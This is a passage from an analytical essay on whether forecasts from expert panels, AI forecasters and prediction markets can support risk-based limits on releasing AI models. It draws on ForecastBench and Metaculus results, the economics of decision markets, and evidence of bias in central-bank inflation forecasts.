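The 0.3% forecast was also soon out of date. Most participants thought AI would not match top virologists until after 2030, but within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. By the experts' own estimate, the risk was then closer to 1.5%. A panel that had seen current test results would have avoided this mistake, which is a strong argument for giving forecasters access to such results.

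Nobody can check whether 1.5% was right either. Telling it apart from 0.3% by counting epidemics would take roughly 250 years. People also may not be able to make such fine distinctions. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post from the institute, describes how people tend to treat a tiny probability as zero until asked to think about it, and then overestimate it. Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could therefore come from asking experts to picture a frightening scenario. Oddly, the median was also lower for a world where half of non-experts can make influenza than for one where AI does well on a test. These forecasts are too imprecise to support a limit that depends on a quarter of a percentage point.

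### AI forecasters in 2026

Abaluck's proposal depends on AI models that forecast as well as the best people. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, the institute's test, which scores AI systems' forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Half the score comes from questions generated automatically from data such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and the other half from questions taken from prediction platforms.

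In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. The gap of 0.020 is more than ten times what the panel member above would lose by reporting 2% instead of 6%. Abaluck re-analysed the data for his June 2026 proposal. He chose the best model in each round using only its earlier results, because choosing it afterwards rewards luck. The best models had improved, and he judged them about level with the median member of the public but still behind superforecasters.

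A month later, the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p ≈ 0.15). The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that these systems are equal to superforecasters.

The comparison also relies on superforecasters' results from 2024, when they last took the test, and on the institute's estimates of how they would have done on newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human benchmark stays the same. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

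*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) objects that, on questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives each entrant the current market price, so an entrant can do well by copying it. By 11 August 2026, the test had scored 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the price. After allowing for the number of entrants, Dominus found none that had clearly beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An AI forecaster estimating the risk from an unreleased model would have no such price to copy.

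The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the stale comparison by testing the best AI systems and ten of its professional forecasters on the same questions in the same season. For yes-or-no questions, it takes each team's median forecast and compares the probabilities the teams gave to the actual outcome. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability to the professionals' probability, so zero is a tie and a negative score means the AI team did worse.

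| Season | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the right answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one per cent. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead was not statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had doubted that language models could compete.

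AI forecasters have therefore more or less met Abaluck's condition on ordinary questions, within six months of his proposal. But the questions in the spring tournament all resolved within months, and a typical one, according to Metaculus, was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, treats it as an open question whether AI forecasters would stay as well calibrated on vaguer questions with longer horizons.

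AI forecasters are also weaker on conditional questions, which a commitment needs them to answer. Alexander reports that about a year ago the institute tested AI systems on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" and found them significantly worse than on plain ones. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. They have started testing forecasts on a version of the strategy game *Civilization*, where a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see both outcomes, which is impossible with a real release.

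### Judging forecasters on more frequent events

Abaluck proposes testing forecasters on frequent precursor events, such as small security failures. The plan assumes that forecasters who are well calibrated on these events will also be well calibrated on rare disasters.

Forecasters' accuracy on precursors is some evidence of how accurate they will be on disasters. Superforecasters stayed accurate when the topics changed, so part of their skill must be general. Checking precursors can also expose a bad theory. *Probing the Improbable* points out that if a risk estimate also predicts smaller, more common disasters, people can check whether those happen as often as it implies. Suppose a panel's reasoning implies five minor break-ins a year and forty occur. Its forecast for major break-ins is then probably too low as well, and there is no good reason to trust its forecast of an AI takeover.

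A good forecasting record proves much less than a bad one. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters included both optimists and pessimists, so choosing the panel by track record would not have settled which risk estimate to use. A good record can even mislead. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a sceptical reply to advocates of superforecasting, notes that the hedge funds whose past results had looked best were the most exposed to the extreme events of 2008. A strategy that earns small, steady gains while ignoring the risk of a rare crash looks excellent until the crash happens. Always predicting no change has the same flaw, yet it beat most individual forecasters in the tournament.

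A recent experiment tested forecasts of one precursor. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to learn three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions made by 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results came in. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete all three tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI. Superforecasters came closest, at 16%, while virologists predicted 40%.

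Forecasters overestimated AI in the laboratory trial. In the earlier biological-risk study, they had underestimated it on a written virology test. Anyone who had raised their forecasts to correct for that mistake would have done even worse on the laboratory trial. Predicting test scores and predicting what people can do with AI in a laboratory seem to be different skills, and the second is closer to what matters for an attack.

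The same people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the others did, the median rose to 0.7%.

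So forecasters see only a weak link between this precursor and the disaster. A panel that predicted every such trial correctly would still have to judge how many capable novices want to start an epidemic, how many would be caught, and how far the disease would spread. The trial tests only the first step. This suggests choosing precursors that are steps towards the harm, and publishing separate estimates for the untested steps.

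Some disasters may have no precursor that anyone has listed. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay by a forecaster at the risk-monitoring group Sentinel, warns against relying on a fixed list of threats, partly because an attacker can switch to another route if one is well defended. A panel might then be right that biological risk is falling while another risk grows.

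Another advantage of starting with a limit on break-ins is that a panel could build a track record of forecasting attempted break-ins within a year or two. The panel's forecast of a takeover could still prompt more testing, but nobody would have grounds to treat 0.9% and 1.1% as different.

### Questions that nobody can settle in time

A panel member who estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 will probably not live to see her score. If the question is about human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened, so someone who puts the chance at zero can never receive a bad score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that feedback in the field is slow and that proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

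One partial solution is reciprocal scoring, which grades people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. The hope is that careful forecasters will converge on the truth, so the best way to predict their forecasts is to work out the right answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this on questions whose answers could be checked. It randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

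That is good evidence for questions where most of the useful information is public, but weaker evidence when one forecaster knows something the others don't. Suppose a panel's median forecast is 0.3%, and one member believes 3% because she has found a flaw in the developer's safeguards. If she is scored on matching the others, her best answer is 0.3%. The persuasion tournament dealt with this by asking for both a personal forecast and a prediction of what others would say, and grading the second. That format would let her report 3% but would not reward her for being right.

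The tournament's reciprocal scores are hard to interpret. People with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure, only five people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, against 12% for AI experts as a whole. If reciprocal scores reflect accuracy, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But superforecasters earned their higher scores by being better at predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that this may be because superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. A developer that used reciprocal scoring to select its panel might therefore be selecting people for belonging to such a group.

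Forecasters can also commit in advance to how new evidence would change their forecasts. The institute has proposed that people who disagree about a risk agree beforehand on which near-term events would change their estimates. A panel could publish, for instance, that it would raise its forecast from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. If the trial found that benefit and the forecast stayed at 0.3%, the panel would have to explain why, decades before anyone could know whether either number was right.

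## What happens to a forecast when the developer acts on it

Most forecasting tests use questions whose outcomes the forecasts can't affect. For example, Tesla delivers the same number of cars whatever the forecasters on Metaculus predict. Under a safety commitment, the developer has promised to act on the forecast and the forecasters know it, so they may end up predicting the developer's reaction instead of the danger.

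### When the forecast always equals the target

Economists ran into this problem when they considered having a central bank target other people's inflation forecasts, taken from surveys or asset prices, instead of its own. Bernanke and Woodford's *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997) found that strictly targeting these forecasts would usually leave the economy without a rational-expectations equilibrium, meaning that no set of forecasts would be right on average once the bank had reacted to them.

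A much simpler model than theirs shows the difficulty. Let next year's inflation be

$$\pi = s - b\,i$$

where $s$ is inflationary pressure that private forecasters can see and the bank can't, and $i$ is how far the bank sets its interest rate above normal. The forecasters know how the bank behaves, so their forecast is $f = s - b\,i$. If they expect the bank to do whatever brings the forecast to the target $\pi^*$, they will forecast $\pi^*$ whatever $s$ is.

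To hit the target, the bank has to set $i = (s - \pi^*)/b$, which requires knowing the pressure $s$. Suppose $b$ is one and the target is 2%. The bank needs a rate one point above normal if the pressure is 3%, and three points above if it is 5%. The forecast is 2% in both cases, so the bank can't tell which it is facing. If it guesses wrong, inflation misses the target, and forecasters who realise this won't forecast 2%.

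A bank could react less strictly, with a rule such as $i = k(f - \pi^*)$. The forecast then carries some information:

$$f - \pi^* = \frac{s - \pi^*}{1 + bk}$$

When $k$ is 1, a point of excess pressure raises the forecast by half a point. When $k$ is 99, it raises the forecast by a hundredth of a point, but a bank that misread the forecast by a tenth of a point would move its interest rate by almost ten points. Bernanke and Woodford also found that policies close to strict targeting are likely to work badly. The weakness of looser forecast-based rules is that several different sets of expectations may each prove right if everyone holds them.

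They concluded that private forecasts may still contain information the bank can use, but that the bank needs an explicit model of the economy to guide its decisions. Bernanke, by then a governor of the Federal Reserve, described another use for outside expectations in *What policymakers can learn from asset prices* (Bernanke, 2004). If markets expect a different interest-rate policy from the one the bank plans, the bank has either explained itself badly or failed to convince people. He warned that a bank that tried to meet the market's expectations would soon be in "a hall of mirrors".

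There is some evidence that successful policy makes forecasts less informative. *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2005) cites a study of surveys in which long-run inflation expectations no longer responded to actual inflation in five countries with inflation targets, including Canada and Sweden, but still did in the United States and the euro area. Central banks want expectations to hold steady, but steady expectations are less useful as early signs of trouble because a bank sees "merely its own reflection" in them.

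The same thing could happen to the developer with the 2% limit. Suppose it promises to add safeguards until the panel's forecast of a break-in falls to 2%, and simply asks the panel how likely a break-in is. Whether the risk without further safeguards is 5% or 20%, the panel expects the developer to bring it down to 2%, so it answers 2%. The developer then adds nothing and releases the model with the risk still at 5% or 20%. No other answer would be right either. If the risk is 5%, a panel that foresaw this might answer 5%, but the developer would then add safeguards and bring the risk below that.

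Company boards have a similar problem when they use the share price to decide whether to replace a chief executive. Suppose the shares are worth $80 under a mediocre chief executive and $60 under a terrible one, and that replacing the terrible one would add $20. If investors expect the board to do so, the price is $80 in both cases, and the board can't tell from it which chief executive it has. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) found that a board can use the price well only if it has fairly precise information of its own, even in a model where investors know the company's true condition. Committing in advance to a rule based on the price doesn't solve the problem, which is discouraging for a developer that wants to bind itself to a market forecast.

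One remedy they suggest is a second market on whether the board will act. If the shares trade at $80 and investors are almost sure the board will replace the chief executive, the board can infer that he is terrible. A developer could similarly ask its panel to estimate both the probability of a break-in and the probability that the developer will change its plans.

### Fixing the plan

A simpler solution is the conditioning assumption in the example, which has the panel take the developer's written plan as given. The panel can then answer 5% for one model and 20% for another, because the question excludes the possibility of the developer stepping in later to reduce the risk.

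A drawback of dropping plans with high forecasts is that nobody can check those forecasts. Suppose a panel assesses twenty plans over several years. The developer carries out the eight that the panel puts at or below 2% risk and drops the other twelve, which it puts above 2%. Outsiders can compare only the eight low forecasts with what happened. If some of the dropped plans had a true risk of 1%, the panel was too cautious about them, but its record won't show this. A developer that complained about an overcautious panel might therefore be right but unable to prove it.

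### Why a conditional probability is not the effect of a choice

Fixing the plan leaves another problem, because the decision to carry it out can itself be evidence about the model. Suppose half of a developer's new models are sound and half have a hidden flaw, with these chances of a break-in within a year:

| Model | If released | If kept for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1% | 0.33% |
| Flawed | 9% | 3% |

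Releasing a model triples the risk, whether the model is sound or flawed. But the developer runs private tests and releases a model only if the results look good. Every sound model passes, and so does one in ten flawed models.

Out of 1,000 models, the developer releases 500 sound ones and 50 flawed ones, and about 1.7% of the released models have a break-in. It keeps the other 450 in-house, all of them flawed, and 3% of those have a break-in. A panel that hasn't seen the tests could correctly forecast a 1.7% chance of a break-in if the developer releases its next model and a 3% chance if it doesn't. Anyone who treated the difference as the effect of releasing would wrongly conclude that release makes models safer.

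The forecast was as low as 1.7% only because the panel expected the developer to hold back models that had failed its tests. If the developer released everything, the risk would average 5%, and for a model that had failed the tests it would be 9%. A developer with a 2% limit could therefore make a serious mistake by treating the 1.7% as permission to release any model, including one that had failed.

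The blogger Dynomight argues in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that markets forecasting the results of a decision share the problems of observational studies. A doctor comparing patients who took a drug with patients who didn't would have the same problem, since sicker patients may be more likely to take it. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight gives the example of Tesla's board deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders bet on the share price in two markets, one that counts only if he is fired and one that counts only if he stays. A higher price in the first market wouldn't show that firing him would help. Traders might think, for instance, that the board would dare to fire him only if the company had an excellent successor ready.

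The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using such markets to make decisions, considers this a smaller problem. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he recommends letting people who have the decision-maker's information trade, and announcing the decision's timing just beforehand so that traders needn't worry about later news. For an AI developer, this means showing the panel the private tests. A panel that knows a model has failed will answer 9%, and it learns nothing more about the model from the decision to release. Hanson's remedy works to the extent that the developer shares what it knows. If its engineers have doubts they never wrote down, part of the bias remains.

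### Decision markets and random choice

In a decision market, Hanson's idea, people bet on what would follow each possible action, and the decision-maker picks the action with the best forecast. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* shows how to get a conditional probability from ordinary contracts, using the example of moving troops and the risk of war. The method would also work for a model release. Suppose one contract trades at 60 cents and pays $1 if the developer releases the model, and another trades at 1.2 cents and pays $1 if the developer releases the model and a break-in follows. Dividing 1.2 by 60 gives a 2% chance of a break-in if the release goes ahead.

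In a decision market, the organiser cancels bets on actions that nobody takes, which gives experts a reason to lie. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two programmers. The market's forecast is that A has a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B has an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she says so, the manager hires B, cancels the bets on A, and pays her nothing for her correction. She earns more by pretending that B's chance is below 70%. The manager then hires A, the worse programmer, and the expert collects her reward for improving the forecast about A.

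An expert who discovers that a risky plan is slightly less risky than others think can profit from this only if the developer carries out the risky plan. She therefore has a reason to make the safer plan look bad.

Othman and Sandholm had already shown in 2010 that no scoring rule of the ordinary kind keeps experts honest in a market where the decision-maker always picks the best-looking action. Chen and colleagues went further and proved that strict incentives for honesty require every action to have some chance of being the one taken. The organiser then divides each score by the probability of the action:

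$$S = \frac{s(P_a)}{d_a}$$

Here $s(P_a)$ is the ordinary score for the forecast about action $a$, and $d_a$ is the probability of taking that action. If the developer carries out a plan with probability 1%, it multiplies the score by 100 when that plan is chosen. The multiplier offsets the low probability, so an expert can't raise her expected score by steering the decision.

If the usual reward for a good forecast is up to $10,000, the developer could have to pay $1 million after carrying out a plan that had a 1% chance of being chosen, and $10 million if the chance was 0.1%. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that would move this risk to a third party. Even with insurance, the decision-maker would still have to carry out bad plans now and then, which Chen and colleagues admit is "simply not credible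 behavior" for a manager.

For a break-in, the extra danger might be small. If a developer has one plan with a 5% risk and another with a 1.5% risk, and chooses the riskier one 1% of the time, its overall risk rises by 0.035 percentage points. But if the harm would kill a million people, a plan with a one-in-a-thousand risk would mean 1,000 expected deaths, and a 1% chance of carrying it out would mean ten. No regulator should accept that to get honest forecasts. Carrying out such a plan would also break the commitment, since the developer promised never to carry out a plan above the limit.

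Other kinds of random choice are easier to defend. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a decision market would otherwise approve, because occasionally skipping a good change does much less harm than adopting a bad one. A developer could cancel one in twenty approved releases at random. This would improve forecasts of what happens without a release, but forecasts of what happens after one could still be biased, as Hanson acknowledges. The developer could also choose randomly between two plans that are both below the limit but use different monitors, for instance, and learn which monitor works better, though neither method would let it check a forecast of 5%.

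These results apply to experts who want the highest possible score. A panel on a fixed salary would gain nothing from either the programmer trick or accuracy. The developer could pay the panel a flat fee for forecasts about release plans and reward its accuracy on questions that always get an answer, such as how many attempted break-ins its monitors will catch next month. Chen and colleagues also leave out experts with a stake in the decision, such as an engineer whose bonus depends on the release.

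### Markets as forecasters

A prediction market could replace the panel. Traders would bet on whether a break-in will follow a stated release plan, and the developer would act if the price implied a risk above 2%. Abaluck wants his AI forecasters to use public market prices as one input, and suggests laboratories could also run internal markets and give employees money they must trade with. Employees may know things that outsiders don't. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but should make prices more accurate.

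Few people trade on questions like this. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* finds that over 80% of trading on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, is on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Low probabilities also discourage trading. Suppose the price implies a 2% chance of a break-in within a year, and a trader is certain there won't be one. She can pay 98 cents for a contract that returns $1, but at an interest rate of 4% she would earn almost twice as much by leaving the money in the bank. So the price could stay at 2% even if every trader thought the risk was far lower, unless the exchange paid interest on their stakes.

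Some traders, including the developer, would have a reason to move the price. Suppose the true risk is 5%, and the developer pushes the price down to 2% by selling ten million contracts at an average of 3.5 cents. Each contract pays $1 if there is a break-in, so the developer should expect to pay out 5 cents per contract and lose $150,000 in total. That loss is worth taking if the lower price lets the developer avoid a delay that would cost $10 million. Other traders could profit by buying the underpriced contracts, which would push the price back up, but in a thin market there may be too few of them.

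Opponents of the release could block it even more cheaply. A rival could buy contracts until the price implied a 10% risk. The developer would then hold back the model, and the exchange would cancel the bets and refund the rival. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* makes the general point that manipulation costs nothing if the market is voided. In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham study a manipulator who wants only to raise the price and doesn't care about trading losses. They propose limiting how far a single trade can move the price, but this would also slow an honest trader who had just discovered a serious flaw in the model.

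For catastrophes, the price would understate the risk even without manipulation, because a contract that pays $1 after a disaster is worth less if money buys little by then. If traders expect a dollar to be worth only a tenth as much to them after the disaster, a contract on a 5% risk will trade at about half a cent. A contract on human extinction would be worth nothing because nobody could collect the payout.

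Prices can also produce forecasts that are too high, because investors will pay extra for protection. The US Treasury sells bonds that protect investors against inflation, and comparing their yields with those of ordinary bonds gives a rough market forecast of inflation. Bernanke cites estimates that this extra payment raises the forecast by 0.35 to 1 percentage point. Light trading in the protected bonds lowers it, and both effects change over time. If errors this large occur in a market for government bonds, a much smaller market on AI break-ins can't reliably distinguish 1.5% from 2%.

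The price becomes even less informative when the developer uses it to prevent the harm. Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) explain that investors with bad news gain less from trading on it if the authorities are likely to intervene, so they are reluctant to make large trades. A trader who found a flaw in a model's safeguards might not bet on a break-in if she expected the developer to fix the flaw as soon as the price rose. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, conclude that a government should sometimes commit to relying less on market prices so that traders still have a reason to trade on what they know.

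### Two proposals for using market forecasts

The economist Scott Sumner has long argued that central banks should target a market forecast of nominal GDP, the total spending in the economy without adjusting for inflation. If the bank only watched the price, it would face the circle that Bernanke and Woodford described. It could avoid this by offering to buy and sell contracts at the target price and seeing which side traders took. Heavy buying would mean traders expected too much spending, and the bank would tighten policy until the buying stopped. But traders who were sure the bank would hit its target would expect to break even, so they would have little reason to trade. A reader commenting on Sumner's *Reply to Nick Rowe* (2013) agreed that policymakers should take market expectations seriously, but doubted that an exchange created only for bets on an economic variable would add much.

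A developer could try something similar by having an exchange sell break-in contracts at a fixed price of 2 cents and adding safeguards until people stopped buying. But a developer may need months to build a new safeguard, whereas a central bank can tighten policy in small steps every day.

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) make a more recent proposal, less ambitious but more practical, in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*. They ask AI laboratories, large technology companies and donors to fund markets on AI capabilities and economic effects, including employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. Most of the money would go to traders who make trading easier, for example by posting offers close to the current price. The economists don't know how much funding this would take. They also don't tie any decision to the prices, so workers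 and governments could use the forecasts without the circularity that arises when a forecast triggers a decision that changes the predicted outcome.

They want contracts to have a clear and checkable result, a data source that will last, an outcome too large for a trader to influence, and enough public interest. A market on break-ins would have trouble meeting most of these criteria. They warn against relying on one company's voluntary reports, but the data would come from the developer's own disclosures. A trader could also buy contracts at 2 cents, trick an agent into entering someone's system, and collect $1 on each. Abaluck's sample question, which asks whether access to GPT-7 was a but-for cause of a biological disaster, would not have a checkable result, because nobody can observe what would have happened without GPT-7.

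A tournament avoids some of these difficulties because forecasters compete for prizes without staking money. In a comment on the proposal, a Metaculus employee points to Metaculus's tournament on AI and jobs, which has a $35,000 prize pool and a team of paid professional forecasters. For a safety commitment, a small panel or tournament seems better than a market, at least until someone shows that a market on a low-probability harm can attract serious trading.

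### A menu of plans

The developer should ask for forecasts on several fixed plans at once. In the running example, the panel's answers might look like this:

| Plan | Forecast of a break-in within twelve months |
|---|---|
| Release with full internet access | 5% |
| Release with restricted access and a monitor | 1.5% |
| The same, for 100 vetted customers only | 0.6% |
| No release, internal use only | 0.4% |

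The developer can now see that the restrictions and the monitor together remove 3.5 points of risk, and that a limited release adds little risk beyond that of using the model internally. Abaluck warns that such forecasts are likely to depend heavily on the details of each intervention, but a developer can specify those details in the plans.

The developer should tell panel members to imagine that the plan was picked by lot, so that they don't treat the choice of plan as evidence. This makes clear that the question is about the plan's effect, but unlike a real lottery, it doesn't reward members for answering honestly. The forecasts for rejected plans therefore still depend on the panel's good faith.

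For that reason, the panel should publish its reasoning along with its numbers. If it rejects the first plan because it expects agents with full internet access to attempt dozens of break-ins, the developer can test that claim in a sealed copy of the internet, even though it will never carry out the plan. Published reasoning also shows when a forecast wrongly assumes that the developer will respond to the risk. A member who puts the risk at 1.5% "because the company would surely step in" has estimated the risk with the company's intervention, not the risk if the plan is carried out.

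With Abaluck's sealed explanations, only the regulator could make these checks. A panel could give the regulator the full version and publish a summary that leaves out the parts that would help an attacker.

The panel also needs to see the evidence, including failed tests and the engineers' doubts. Otherwise it will have to guess at this from the developer's behaviour, as in the example where release looked safe. The panel's access has to continue after the release. If the developer restores full internet access for one large customer, it is no longer following the plan that received the 1.5% forecast, and it needs a new forecast before making the change.

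## How institutions have distorted their own forecasts

A forecaster who publishes exactly what she believes can still make an honest error. A forecast is distorted when something other than the evidence influences it, such as a wish to look on course or to win a vote. This can happen without anyone lying. A forecaster may honestly answer a question that her employer worded to suit itself, or gradually come to believe whatever causes the least trouble. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic could have the second effect. Central banks and finance ministries have produced enough forecasts for economists to look for such distortions, although statistical tests can't establish motive.

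### Tests for a biased forecast

The simplest test for bias subtracts each forecast from the outcome and averages the differences. *The Bias and Efficiency of the ECB Inflation Projections* (Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita, 2021) applied this test to the European Central Bank's confidential quarterly forecasts from the end of 1999 to the end of 2019, with between 73 and 81 forecasts for each horizon. The average error was never more than 0.14 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

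A bank's average forecast error can be zero even if its forecasts are half a point too low when inflation is high and half a point too high when it is low, because the errors can cancel out. Granziera and colleagues therefore split the forecasts by whether inflation was above or below 1.8% when the staff made them. This was the figure they used for the bank's target.

| Quarters ahead | Average error when inflation was above target | Average error when inflation was below target |
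|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| 8 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

A positive error means inflation was higher than forecast. The forecasts were biased towards the target, mostly when inflation was above it. The bias was largest in forecasts about a year ahead and was no longer statistically significant at two years.

Another check is whether forecasters respond fully to news. If they do, the direction of their latest revision does not predict their next error. In forecasts three quarters ahead, the ECB's staff seem to have revised too little. Granziera and colleagues estimate that the staff gave new information a weight of 0.64 when inflation was above target and 0.77 when it was below, where 1 means full use of the information.

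The staff may have been wary of making changes they would later have to reverse. Errors in their assumptions about future oil prices, exchange rates and interest rates did not explain the bias, though allowing for oil prices weakened it. Granziera and colleagues suspect, but do not claim to have shown, that the bank was managing expectations, since a published forecast of falling inflation can help bring inflation down.

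### When every forecast returns to target

A third test is whether forecasts return to target more reliably than inflation does. Tura-Gawron (2018), in *Inflation Forecast or Forecast(s) Targeting?*, examined 44 sets of forecasts that Sweden's central bank published between 2009 and 2016. For one measure of inflation, the three-year forecasts differed from the 2% target by 0.06 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.18. Where the outcome was known, inflation differed from the forecast by 1.10 points on average.

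Goodhart and Pradhan (2023), in *A Snapshot of Central Bank (Two Year) Forecasting*, found much the same at the Bank of England, the ECB and the Federal Reserve. From 2011 to 2019, the Bank of England's two-year forecasts averaged exactly 2% but were typically off by 0.74 points.

As in Svensson's model, a central bank that does its job should publish forecasts that stay at the target while outcomes vary, because shocks arrive after it has brought its forecast to target. A lazy bank that always wrote down 2% would also publish flat forecasts, so readers can't distinguish the two kinds of bank by the flat forecasts alone.

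The direction of the misses is more informative, because shocks should cause misses in both directions. Goodhart and Pradhan fitted a line through the origin relating outcomes to forecasts. A slope of 1 means the forecasts were right on average, and a slope of 1.3 means inflation ran about 30% higher than forecast. For the ECB, the slope was 1.30 before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.79 from 2011 to 2019. Over the whole period up to 2019 it was 1.08, which is close to 1 only because the errors in those two long periods offset each other. Before the crisis, the bank kept forecasting that inflation would fall from a little over 2% to about 1.7%, but it never did.

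Goodhart and Pradhan reject the idea that the banks knowingly published false forecasts, because hundreds of people in many countries worked on them over decades and somebody would have told the press. Goodhart sat on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee from 1997 and saw no conscious deception. The two economists mainly blame a mistaken belief that households and firms expected inflation to return to target and would set wages and prices accordingly. They argue that households pay more attention to grocery prices than to central banks.

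They also describe a period when the Bank of England was willing to forecast that it would miss its inflation target. In early 2009, it predicted that inflation would be 0.5% two years later, far below target, but the actual figure was 3.6%. A forecast that departs from the number an institution would prefer may be more candid, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

Goodhart's earlier account of the same committee complicates the defence. *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption* (Goodhart, 2005) describes the committee's "inbuilt dislike" of publishing a forecast in which inflation failed to return close to target after about two years. He thought this dislike was healthy because it made the committee act promptly. While the forecast assumed a constant interest rate, the only respectable way to bring forecast inflation back to target was to change the rate immediately.

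A developer that dislikes a forecast above 2% could respond usefully by adding safeguards, or it could try to lower the forecast without reducing the risk. Its choice depends largely on which is easier and on who controls the forecast.

### Forecasts written for a committee

Charemza and Ladley (2016), in *Central banks’ forecasts and their bias*, compared inflation forecasts prepared for rate-setting committees with forecasts that don't feed into rate decisions, in countries with inflation targets. The comparison is useful because both kinds of forecast face the same shocks. They found that the committee forecasts may lean towards the target, but found no clear evidence that the others do.

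They also modelled a committee that votes on the basis of a forecast that someone may have altered. When expected inflation was already fairly close to target, altering the forecast made the committee less likely to hit the target, even if the person altering it meant well. Inflation also became more persistent. The damage was smaller if committee members learned from experience how to read the forecasts. An AI developer's staff might similarly understate a risk in a forecast to prevent what they saw as an overreaction, and leave the decision-makers too relaxed about it.

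Researchers can study individuals' motives for distorting forecasts by looking at the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, the FOMC. The governors in Washington always vote, and most of the regional bank presidents take turns voting, but all of them submit forecasts. A president without a vote can still try to influence the debate by submitting an extreme forecast.

Rülke and Tillmann (2010), in *Do FOMC Members Herd?*, looked for this in the forecasts of 18 members from 1992 to 1998. If a member's inflation forecast is above her colleagues' average and is her best estimate, inflation should turn out lower than she forecast about half the time. If it does so more often, she has probably exaggerated her disagreement. The reverse applies to forecasts below the average.

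The outcome fell on the side that suggests exaggeration 64% of the time for non-voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) and 57% of the time for voting members, though the figure for voters is not significantly different from half. Tillmann's *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC* (2011) found that non-voters who favoured tighter policy overpredicted inflation relative to the consensus, and those who favoured looser policy underpredicted it.

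This fits strategic forecasting, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The seven-point gap between voters and non-voters has a standard error of about six points, so it could be chance. Forecasts and policy views could also go together for an innocent reason, since people who expect high inflation want higher interest rates. *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC* (Schultefrankenfeld, 2017) found that members who voted for a higher rate than the majority also forecast higher inflation and lower unemployment, even though having a vote gave them less need to exaggerate. On the other hand, Rülke and Tillmann found no sign of exaggeration in non-voters' growth forecasts, which suggests that non-voters were not simply poor forecasters.

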